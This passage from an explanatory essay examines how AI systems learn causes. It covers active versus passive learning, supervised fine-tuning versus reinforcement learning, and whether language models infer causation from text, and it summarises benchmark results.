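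They also describe a related error in which the hidden fact is who is acting. In their example, players choose diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter start with hearts and win, but only an eighth win with three diamonds. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time. It favours hearts because most players in its data who started with diamonds later chose hearts and lost, although the model itself would keep choosing diamonds and win.

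For full-scale language models, the evidence is indirect. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Self-delusion would produce this behaviour, but a model might also defend a wrong answer because people in its training text rarely contradict themselves halfway through an explanation.

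*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning stating that its second-choice action was correct. Even when the agent had given its original choice a probability of at least 95 per cent, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. It always switched when that probability was below 70 per cent. Neutral sentences of similar form did not have this effect, so the content mattered. The agent evidently gave great weight to a claim in its own reasoning, although no new evidence supported it. But the researchers wrote that claim, and they did not compare its effect with that of the same claim from someone who might know the right action.

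A direct test needs to compare a language model's estimates for an informed player's choice and for its own. The model could read records of the player opening boxes, choose a box itself and then estimate the chance of a prize before looking inside. It should answer 100 per cent for the player's choice and 50 per cent for its own.

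## How much does active learning add?

A learner that acts can have three advantages over one that only reads records: it can intervene to separate a cause from whatever usually accompanies it, choose the cases it is most unsure about, and find out what happens when it makes a mistake. Lampinen and colleagues argue that passive learning can teach causal strategies, but they accept that active learning can be much more effective for people, animals and artificial agents. To find out why, researchers compare learners that differ only in who chose the data.

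In a "yoked" design, one learner chooses the tests, and a second sees those tests and their results. Suppose one of eight switches controls a lamp. A learner who can flip several switches at once can find it in three tests by halving the possibilities each time, while a learner who is shown tests of single switches in random order needs 4.4 on average. A yoked partner who watches the three well-chosen tests learns just as quickly as the person who chose them. But if the partner already knows that the first four switches don't control the lamp, a test of those four teaches them nothing.

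### People who act and people who watch

In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) gave people unreliable evidence about a causal chain, in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third. Some participants intervened on the chain and others only observed it, and all then picked the causal model most likely to have produced the data. Those who intervened were right more often. Interventions usually give more information about causes than observations do, but two further experiments ruled that out as the explanation. Timing may have helped instead, since whatever changes just after a person acts is probably an effect of the action.

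Other comparisons are less fair to the watchers, who have less information because they don't know what anyone did. If two lights come on together after someone switches on the left one, the left light probably controls the right one. A person who sees only the lights can't tell which controls the other, or whether a hidden switch controls both. In the introduction to their study of children's causal learning, Sobel and Sommerville (2010) write that adults learn causes better from their own actions than from the same data without knowing which actions produced it. They cite Lagnado and Sloman's work and *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003). Four-year-olds show a similar advantage.

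When children know what the interventions were, choosing them themselves may not matter much. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children from the age of six or seven could work out a causal chain by intervening on it. Those who chose more informative interventions were right more often. In a second experiment, the children neither chose nor carried out the interventions, and they did no worse.

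However, the quality of the interventions no longer predicted how well the children did. The researchers suggest that children learn differently when someone else acts. It is also possible that the children who chose good interventions in the first experiment already understood the problem better, in which case their choices partly reflected that understanding rather than producing it.

### Two agents with the same experience

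The gap is much larger for some artificial agents. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) based its design on a 1963 experiment with pairs of young animals. Both animals in a pair received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

In the machine version, one agent plays an Atari game and a second learns from the first agent's records. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. They have the same network design and train on the same batches of data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differ. At regular intervals, each agent plays alone so that the researchers can compare their scores.

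Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did far worse than the active one. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average. The active agent had based its actions on the same screen images that the passive agent received, so information hidden from the passive agent can't explain the gap.

The likely cause is that the passive agent never tests its own mistaken estimates. Suppose that moving left is worth 10 points, moving right 4 and jumping 2. A good player nearly always moves left, so its records contain few jumps. A network trained on those records might estimate that jumping is worth 12. An active agent with that estimate would jump, earn less than expected and lower the estimate. The passive agent would jump whenever it played alone, but its training data would still come from a player that rarely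 jumps.

Several variations support this explanation:

- When the active agent took more random actions, which put more of the rarely chosen ones into the records, the passive agent's relative performance improved.
- When the passive agent trained more on the same data, it got worse.
- When 10 to 20 per cent of its data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and an even mixture of both agents' data closed it.

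A passive agent can even lose a skill it already has. Ostrovski and colleagues stopped training an agent, let it keep playing to produce data, and trained an identical copy on that data. The copy's play collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. It predicted those rewards well, but its estimates for rare actions were bad enough to ruin its play.

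Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent to match the active agent's estimates for every possible action, including those the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap between the two agents' performance and closed it in some games. So much of what the passive agent lacked was information that another agent could supply.

These results apply less directly to imitation, including next-token prediction. A model that imitates a player who nearly always moves left will also move left, and doesn't need to estimate the value of jumping.

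### A poor test of imitation

Imitators can fail for other reasons. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated, three-object version of the light-up machine that other researchers later gave to GPT-5. The rule is again that either one or two objects of the right kind must be present. An agent can try as many combinations as it likes before it starts a quiz about which objects work. It gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer, so a perfect score is 3.

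They trained two kinds of imitator on records of other players. One used standard behavioural cloning, and the other was a decision transformer, which reads a sequence of past events and chooses actions that fit a target reward. The table gives the imitators' average scores over 100 games.

| Source of the records | Behavioural cloning | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.22 | 0.16 |
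| Random play, at least 5 steps of exploration | −0.16 | 2.06 |
| Random play, at least 15 steps of exploration | 0.04 | 2.37 |
| A trained reinforcement-learning agent (the best of four for the transformer) | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Behavioural cloning was close to useless whatever the source of the data, but passivity was probably not the main reason. The cloned network reacted only to its current observation, and the same observation can call for different answers under different rules. It needed a memory of its experiments, like the one the decision transformer had. The records were also poor demonstrations. A random player had a 50 per cent chance of starting the quiz at each step, so seven out of eight had started it by the third step. Lampinen and colleagues' imitators, which learned to experiment, had a memory and copied an expert who tested every variable.

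Kosoy and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents, which acted during training, learned the game when training covered all the possible rules but did badly on rules left out of training. There were only a handful of possible rules, so the agents may not have seen enough variety to generalise. The active agents beat the cloned ones on familiar rules, but the experiment offers little evidence that active learners generalise better.

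### Fine-tuning on given text or on the model's own

For language models, the closest comparison is between supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers and reinforcement learning on answers the model writes itself. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, they continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power for each.

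One task was to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Under the rules stated in the prompts, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate a city using compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives the share of card problems solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the test rules.

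| Test | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved the scores modestly, while supervised fine-tuning badly damaged an ability the model already had. In the reinforcement-learning setup, a program also checked each answer, and the model could then revise it. The gain on the text card game was 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten, so part of the benefit came from feedback and repeated attempts.

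#### Prompts that never changed

The card game's training prompts were perfectly confounded because "use the value stated in the prompt" and "a king is worth 10" always gave the same answer. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that this confounding caused most of the failure, rather than supervised fine-tuning itself. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

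The Sokoban training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. In one test, the prompt told the model to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Lin and colleagues scored this test twice, by the new names and by the old ones, much as the game of coloured shapes could be scored by colour and by shape. They then replaced the names of the moves with random words in each training example, and the prompt explained what each word meant. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. The table gives success rates for a Qwen model.

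| Training | Original puzzle | Numbered moves, scored by the new names | Numbered moves, scored by the old names | Larger puzzle with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, moves only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| Supervised, moves only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% | 28% |
| Supervised, with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 0% | 40% |
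| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 0% | 10% |

The first model could still solve the puzzle under the new instructions, but it ignored them and used the old names. Varying the names separated the two rules and fixed the problem without active learning. Written reasoning also helped a lot, even when the names never varied, though it helped a Llama model less, which reached 43 per cent with numbered moves.

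The results are weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average score on the tests themselves. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43 per cent of the original puzzles, so it had not learned the task properly. The written reasoning also came from another model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

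#### Unequal amounts of data

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may learn from very different numbers of answers, even with the same set of questions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and tested it on 12 tasks that required other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each maths problem, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the 12 tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did less well.

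Hou and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. This model did nearly as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of attempts, made it as good or slightly better. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were right. The best results came from a mixture in which 90 per cent of the attempts were by the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent by a larger model.

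A passive learner can therefore match an active one by training on the active one's output. But someone has to train the active model first, so this does not show that developers can do without reinforcement learning.

Some of the apparent difference in generalisation may also come from how the models format their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7 per cent, while the model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 per cent. The second score is far below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. This test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages over the 12 tasks.

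A comparison can also mislead if training stops too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell during supervised fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning, then recovered and passed its starting level.

### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in preserving what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as it improved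 the new skill, most sharply when that skill was maths.

The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this by the average over questions x of

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where π₀(y | x) is the probability of answer y before fine-tuning and π(y | x) is the probability afterwards. A curve based on this quantity explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models.

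Reinforcement learning tends to produce a small shift because it can reward only answers the model already gives. If each answer is either right or wrong, and the model is flexible enough, the perfect policy nearest to the original model keeps the right answers in their original proportions. Suppose a model solves a card problem by reading the stated value of a king in 60 per cent of its attempts and by assuming that a king is worth 10 in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. The nearest perfect policy reads the value in 60/70, or 86 per cent, of its attempts and assumes it in 14 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning could move the model entirely to the second method if the demonstrations used it.

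A model can get this reduction in forgetting without learning from its mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this because another group had credited reinforcement learning's lower rate of forgetting to its use of wrong answers. When they trained a model only on the correct answers it had written, it forgot about as little as it did with full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from a different model led to about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

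A model can also keep its old abilities when trained on answers it did not generate. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved these abilities as well as reinforcement learning did. In the small image network, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the shift preserved them better than reinforcement learning did.

### When no action separates the features

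Staying close to the original model helps only if that model relies on the right feature. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the model already took 80.8 per cent of steps correctly under the new rules before reinforcement learning began, so it had behaviour worth preserving. In the card game, when they started from a model that had had too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance on the new rules. A model that treats every king as 10 earns full reward if every training prompt gives kings that value, so its own attempts never expose the mistake.

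The odd-one-out agents trained without explanations were in the same position. They acted throughout training but still favoured colour, because no available action separated it from shape. Acting can correct self-delusion by exposing a model's wrong guesses, but a colour rule that always earns the reward never produces a wrong guess.

An agent that can create a deconfounding example still needs a reason to do so. Experimenting with the magic wand increased reward because the features indicated different choices in the final trial. If colour and shape had indicated the same choice there too, an agent that chose by colour would have earned just as much reward without experimenting.

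## What can a language model learn about causes from text?

A language model cannot run experiments during pretraining, such as putting a red circle next to a blue square to see which one earns the reward, but it can read reports of experiments that other people ran. Researchers disagree about how much these reports help it learn about causes.

Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a system fitted to observed data can only answer questions about associations, whatever its training objective and however large the dataset. A shop's sales records show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because past price rises happened under different conditions. According to Pearl, no learning machine of the time could predict the effect of an intervention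 it had not encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes.

The causal hierarchy theorem implies this for sales records, but text is different because it can describe interventions. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked whether AI programs were still at the first level, Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information from the two higher levels.

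Pearl gave ChatGPT a puzzle about a firing squad. A captain signals two soldiers, both fire, and either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. After several prompts, ChatGPT correctly answered no. Pearl still thought it had no causal model and could not transfer the answer to a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations.

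### Reciting causes

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar view. One can learn that air gets colder as one climbs a mountain either by analysing measurements of altitude and temperature or by reading about it on Wikipedia. The paper conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly when their training text contained the relevant facts, so the models are like parrots reciting what other people worked out.

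Zečević and colleagues express this with a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables can be facts about another causal model. One variable might be whether altitude affects temperature, and another whether an encyclopedia article reports that it does. The first influences the second, so a language model that learns correlations between sentences also learns something about how altitude and temperature are related. They call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem. Causal conclusions still require causal assumptions, but here the assumptions are part of the observational data. However, people also write false sentences about causes, and a language model can learn those in the same way.

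*Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that language models gave correct causal arguments about 97 per cent of the time on basic tasks and 86 per cent on harder ones. A model could achieve much of this by recalling arguments from its training text, so high scores on familiar questions are weak evidence against the view that models only parrot that text.

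Zečević and colleagues write that a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever it learned that answer. By that standard, a model that only repeats correct interventional answers about altitude from its training text counts as causal for those questions. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model can work out causal answers that nobody wrote down.

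Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, argue that a language model can learn about causes from text. Like Lampinen and colleagues, they point out that passively received data can include interventions. Their example is from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks to ten inches. She then reasons that eating a cake will get her into the garden either way, because she can reach the key if she grows and creep under the door if she shrinks. She eats the cake and grows. The passage contains two interventions, their results, and Alice's reasoning about the second before she carries it out.

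### Counterfactuals about 59,049 small systems

When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to tell whether it is inferring an answer or repeating one from its training data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte therefore trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an invented language, so they knew everything in its training data.

The language describes systems of four variables, V₁ to V₄. Each variable is the sum of a constant, random noise and the weighted values of earlier variables:

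Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ Vᵢ

The four constants and six possible arrows each have a value of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. Each system has an arbitrary four-letter code, and every training string starts with a marker for its type, followed by one of these codes.

There are two types of string. A data string records the values of the variables after someone has set none, one or two of them. An inference string contains a counterfactual problem and its solution. It lists one or two observed values and up to two interventions, then gives the mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had.

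To solve a counterfactual problem, one uses the observations to work out the noise, then changes the variable and recalculates. Suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and someone observes V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 2.1. The noise U₂ must have been 0.1, so if V₁ had been −1, V₂ would have been −0.9.

During training, the model saw only data strings for 1,000 of the systems, about 3,000 per system. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then asked it counterfactual questions about these systems. The table compares its average error with that of a baseline that always gives the average answer.

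| What the model had seen of the system | Baseline error | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| Data and solved counterfactuals | 2.340 | 0.017 |
| Data only | 2.237 | 0.016 |

The numbers in the strings have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means the model was nearly always exactly right. It could not have memorised the answers, because it had never seen a solved counterfactual for any of these 1,000 systems. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have combined what it had discovered about each system with a general method of inference, which it learned from the other 58,049 systems.

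They also looked for the causal structure inside the network by training a linear decoder to identify each of the ten weights from the network's activations just after it had read a system's code. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the best layer for each weight, the decoder was right 65 to 77 per cent of the time for the six arrows and 50 to 100 per cent for the four constants. This is much less accurate than the network's own answers, so the network probably also stores the structure in forms that a linear decoder can't detect.

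Butkus and Kriegeskorte then altered the activations until the decoder classified one absent arrow as present. In the example they show, the network's answers changed to those that would be correct if the system had that arrow. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it suggests the network uses the representation to calculate its answers.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to build and use causal models by predicting text, which contradicts the strong claim that training on prediction can never produce causal reasoning. But the systems it used are unusually easy to learn. They have no hidden common causes, so the experiment does not test whether the model can cope with confounding. Arrows also always run from a lower-numbered variable to a higher one. Under these two conditions, one could determine every weight from records of undisturbed systems alone, by regressing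 each variable on the earlier ones. Counterfactuals usually require more than interventional data, but here the solved examples demonstrate the additive form that all the systems share.

### Mistaking word order for causation

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether an existing language model, Llama 2 (2023), could infer causes from the kinds of statement that people use to infer them, such as which of two events came first. They invented 100 events with names like "event5", linked them in a causal graph, and wrote 36,000 short scenarios that described the events without saying what caused what. They fine-tuned the model on these scenarios.

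In the first test, the scenarios described only the order of events. For each pair in which X caused Y, Joshi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to three statements: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave the first statement the highest probability.

| Wording in training | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
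|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

Both training sentences mean the same thing, as do both test sentences. The model had learned only which name comes first. The model showed the same pattern when Joshi and colleagues replaced the causal statements with vague ones such as "X is related to Y", and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did no better. The scoring made this error easy to detect because it used only the probability of the last event name in the sentence. A model that had learned only that event9 tends to come after event5 would give a higher score to any sentence with the names in that order.

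Order of mention is also a clue in ordinary text, though a weak one. Joshi and colleagues took 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched a large public collection of training text for passages where the cause and effect appeared close together. The cause came first 60.77 per cent of the time. In the fine-tuning data, the order never varied, so the confounding was perfect. Reversing the order in 10 per cent of the sentences was enough to reduce the model's reliance on it, much as a few mismatched images help an image classifier.

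Word order can be good evidence of how each token in a text depends on earlier ones. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of these dependencies if the tokens are ordered in time and meet standard assumptions. But the order in which a sentence mentions cancer and smoking has no bearing on which causes the other in a patient.

#### After this, therefore because of this

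With the order of mention randomised, the model could draw some correct conclusions from the fine-tuning text:

| Statement in the text | Correct conclusion | Model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.7% | 33.3% |
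| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model also tended to infer that X caused Y merely because X happened before Y, a fallacy known as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*. All three sizes of Llama 2 did this more often than guessing would explain, and the larger models did it more. The 7-billion-parameter model chose "X causes Y" 71.29 per cent of the time when the only other option was "X does not cause Y".

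Joshi and colleagues reduced the error by adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause each other. For pairs without such statements, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". They count this as a correction, since the model had learned that one event can precede another without causing it. But X did cause Y in all of these test pairs, and time order cannot establish either answer. The right response would have been "there is no way to tell", but the test did not include that option.

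The wording of the training sentences may also partly explain the poor results on counterfactuals, because it is hard to follow. In a typical sentence, the question is whether event84 would still happen if event58 had not occurred and event84 "has no other causes", and the answer is yes. Larger models learned to recognise the absence of a causal link from such sentences, but they did no better than guessing when a link was present.

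### When observations contradict experiments

Unlike these two studies, *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which the correlation between two variables has the opposite sign to the causal effect. If doctors give a medicine mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it can recover less often than those who don't, even though the medicine helps. In Xun's test worlds, a hidden variable Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y. X and Y move in opposite directions in the records, although increasing X would raise Y.

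Xun trained small transformers with 25.7 million parameters on a stream of new worlds, each with 5 to 12 variables. Each prompt contained a few records from one world, marked as observations or interventions, followed by a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. To score a model on a world, Xun asked it about five values of X and fitted a straight line to its answers. A slope above 0.05 counted as right, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

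The first experiment tested whether more interventional training data improves causal reasoning. The prompts contained only observations, and the share of interventional examples in training rose from zero to 100 per cent across six training mixes. The slope had the right sign in 50, 30, 20, 40, 40 and 40 per cent of worlds, respectively. The slopes became steeper, from 0.169 to 0.384 in size, but still tended to have the wrong sign.

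Z is hidden, so a prompt with only observations does not reveal the effect of X on Y. In most of the training questions, X and Y were not confounded, and their correlation had the same sign as the effect. Xun notes that following the correlation was therefore a sensible guess. The test worlds were selected because this guess fails in them. A prompt that contains both the right answer and the misleading correlation is a more informative test.

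Xun's main comparison includes such a case. It uses three models trained only on interventional questions. Each model had a different kind of record in its training prompts and was tested with that same kind in 50 worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

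#### How many reversals are noise

Even a perfect reader of these records would sometimes get the direction wrong, because each intervention record is a single noisy measurement and four of them can slope downward by chance when the true slope is upward. In a simulation, fitting the best line through the records gave the wrong direction in 26 per cent of worlds. Xun therefore gave the models eight independent sets of records for each question and averaged their answers, which lowered the expected error rate to 9 per cent, or between four and five worlds in 50.

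So the four reversals with interventions alone are about what chance would produce, while 19 and 29 are far more. Xun retrained the model from two other random starts and got similar results for mixed prompts, with 18 and 19 reversals.

#### Taking the observations away

The model trained on mixed prompts had learned to use interventions, but the observations interfered. Xun showed this by changing the prompts without further training. Doubling the number of intervention records did not help, but removing the observations raised the average slope from −0.09 to +0.56 of its true value, and the model was right in 7 of 9 worlds.

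Nine worlds is a very small sample, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. Xun kept four intervention records in the prompt, varied the number of observations, and compared the results in 37 worlds.

| Observations in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

The observations did harm mainly because of their content, not the space they took up. Across 33 worlds, the model was right in 16 when it had four genuine observations and in 25 when zeros replaced all their values. It was right in 21 when the observations came from a different world and in 20 when their correlations were scrambled. So any realistic numbers did some harm, and numbers with the misleading correlation probably did the most.

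Xun also copied the network's internal activations from a run with zeros into a run with real observations. Replacing the early- and middle-layer activations at the observation positions restored almost all of the lost slope, while replacing those at other positions had little effect.

#### A test that "always up" would pass

The 41 correct worlds are less impressive because X raised Y in every test world and the effects in training were also positive, so a model that always answered "up" would have scored 50 out of 50. This mattered when Xun tested the models on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems. X lowered Y in 27 of those worlds, and the model trained on interventions alone got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27.

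Xun then retrained the models with positive and negative effects equally likely. In worlds like those in training, the model with only interventions in its prompts now produced slopes averaging 0.74 of their true value, so it had learned to infer an effect's direction from the records. The corresponding figure for the model with mixed prompts was −0.06, so it had learned almost nothing about direction. But on the CLadder worlds, both retrained models still tended to give positive answers. Observations therefore do interfere, but the ability they suppress is less general than one would infer from the headline figure.

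Making the models larger did not solve the problem. At 0.93 billion parameters, the model with mixed prompts reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where its answers were readable (31.8 per cent), and the model with interventions alone reversed it in 3 of 50. But the interventions-only model was right in only 14 worlds, compared with 41 for the small version, because most of its slopes were flat. Xun could not determine whether the larger models needed more training or different settings, so this is weak evidence about scale in general.

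### Why the three studies disagree

| | Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Joshi and colleagues | Xun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about causes | Results of interventions | Time, place and counterfactual statements | Observations, interventions or both |
| Misleading clue | None | Order of mention, then time order | Correlation from a hidden cause |
| Where the facts about a system are | In the weights | In the weights | In the prompt |
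| Training on causal questions | Yes, for other systems | No, except in the final experiment | Yes, for other worlds |

The successful transformer's training text contained the results of interventions and nothing that contradicted them, and thousands of solved problems rewarded it for turning such results into counterfactual answers. In Llama 2's case, a statement about which event came first could never establish a cause, and the model could predict the fine-tuning text without drawing any conclusions about causes. It might have learned suitable rules of inference in pretraining, but the ones it used were partly wrong.

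The first two studies both placed the facts about each system in the weights but got opposite results, so where the knowledge was stored doesn't explain the difference. The studies differed in whether training made it useful to combine those facts. Xun's models had such training but still failed when the prompt included observations, because observations had usually been reliable during training.

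Misleading information is easier to remove from a prompt than from what a model learned in pretraining. Xun could remove misleading observations from a prompt and recover most of the ability within the same model. The Chinchilla test put all its evidence in the prompt and included no observational records that could compete with the experimental results, so its success is compatible with the failures Xun found.

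Associations in the weights can also override data in the prompt. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models data about a drink's effect on health and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was good for people and "UltraSugar" was bad for them, whatever the data showed. The name did not affect Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but it called the drink beneficial every time, so it too was right in only two of the four cases. These models are now old, but the test is still useful because a model that just repeated causal facts about sugar would fail it as GPT-4o and Gemini did.

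### How current models do on causal-inference tests

Results in 2026 depend heavily on the kind of problem. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested models on newly generated questions in the style of CLadder, which covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. GPT-4 answered 71.0 per cent correctly, compared with 76.3 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.2 and 66.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 50.7 to 94.2 per cent across ten kinds of question, and an average over such different skills is weak evidence of whether a model "understands causation".

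Agents that can analyse data do much better on ordinary confounding. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, models passed about 95 per cent of the tasks where the effect could be worked out despite confounding. The models differed in the accuracy of their numerical estimates. On the hard version, five recent models had an average error of at most 0.154, while four others had errors between 0.41 and 1.65.

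The models had much more trouble with "front-door" problems, where the common cause is hidden but the data still determine the effect. Suppose that health-conscious people are more likely to take a vitamin pill and also more likely to recover from an illness, and nobody recorded who is health-conscious. If the pill works only by raising the level of the vitamin in the blood, and health-consciousness does not affect that level in any other way, an analyst can estimate the two steps separately and combine them:

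P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

where x is taking the pill or not, m is the vitamin level and y is recovery. In an invented population, half the people take the pill. The level is high in 80 per cent of those who do and 20 per cent of those who don't. Their recovery rates are:

| | High vitamin level | Low vitamin level |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 90% | 70% |
| Did not take it | 50% | 30% |

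In the records, 86 per cent of pill-takers recover, compared with 34 per cent of the others, a gap of 52 percentage points. The inner sum of the formula averages each column over the two halves of the population, giving recovery rates of 70 per cent with a high level and 50 per cent with a low one. If everyone took the pill, recovery would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent. If nobody did, it would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 per cent, so the pill's real effect is 12 percentage points.

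On the 30 hard tasks of this kind in *CausalDS*, the average pass rate was 40.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83.3 per cent, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, passed 4.2 per cent. The typical mistake was to refuse to give an estimate, apparently because a hidden common cause normally does make the effect impossible to determine. Models that answered usually gave good estimates. A model could not pass these tasks just by reciting the warning that correlation is not causation, so the two best models were usually doing more than that.

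Part of this success comes from letting models run code. Du and colleagues compared answers that models gave directly from the data with answers based on statistical analyses that the models wrote and ran. Code helped in all six of their categories and narrowed the gap between models. A model that can run code can recall the right method and leave the arithmetic to a program, as most human analysts do.

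#### Knowing the causes but not the numbers

People often write that one thing causes another without saying how common either is. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used ten large datasets, on subjects such as income, diabetes and drug use, to test models' answers about the US population. The answers matched the real distributions poorly. They argue that this also limits how well models can answer causal questions, because even a correct causal graph is not enough to answer them without the right probabilities.

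A language model may have learned that sun, not shorts, makes people buy ice cream, but it can't predict a town's ice cream sales without information about how often the sun shines there.

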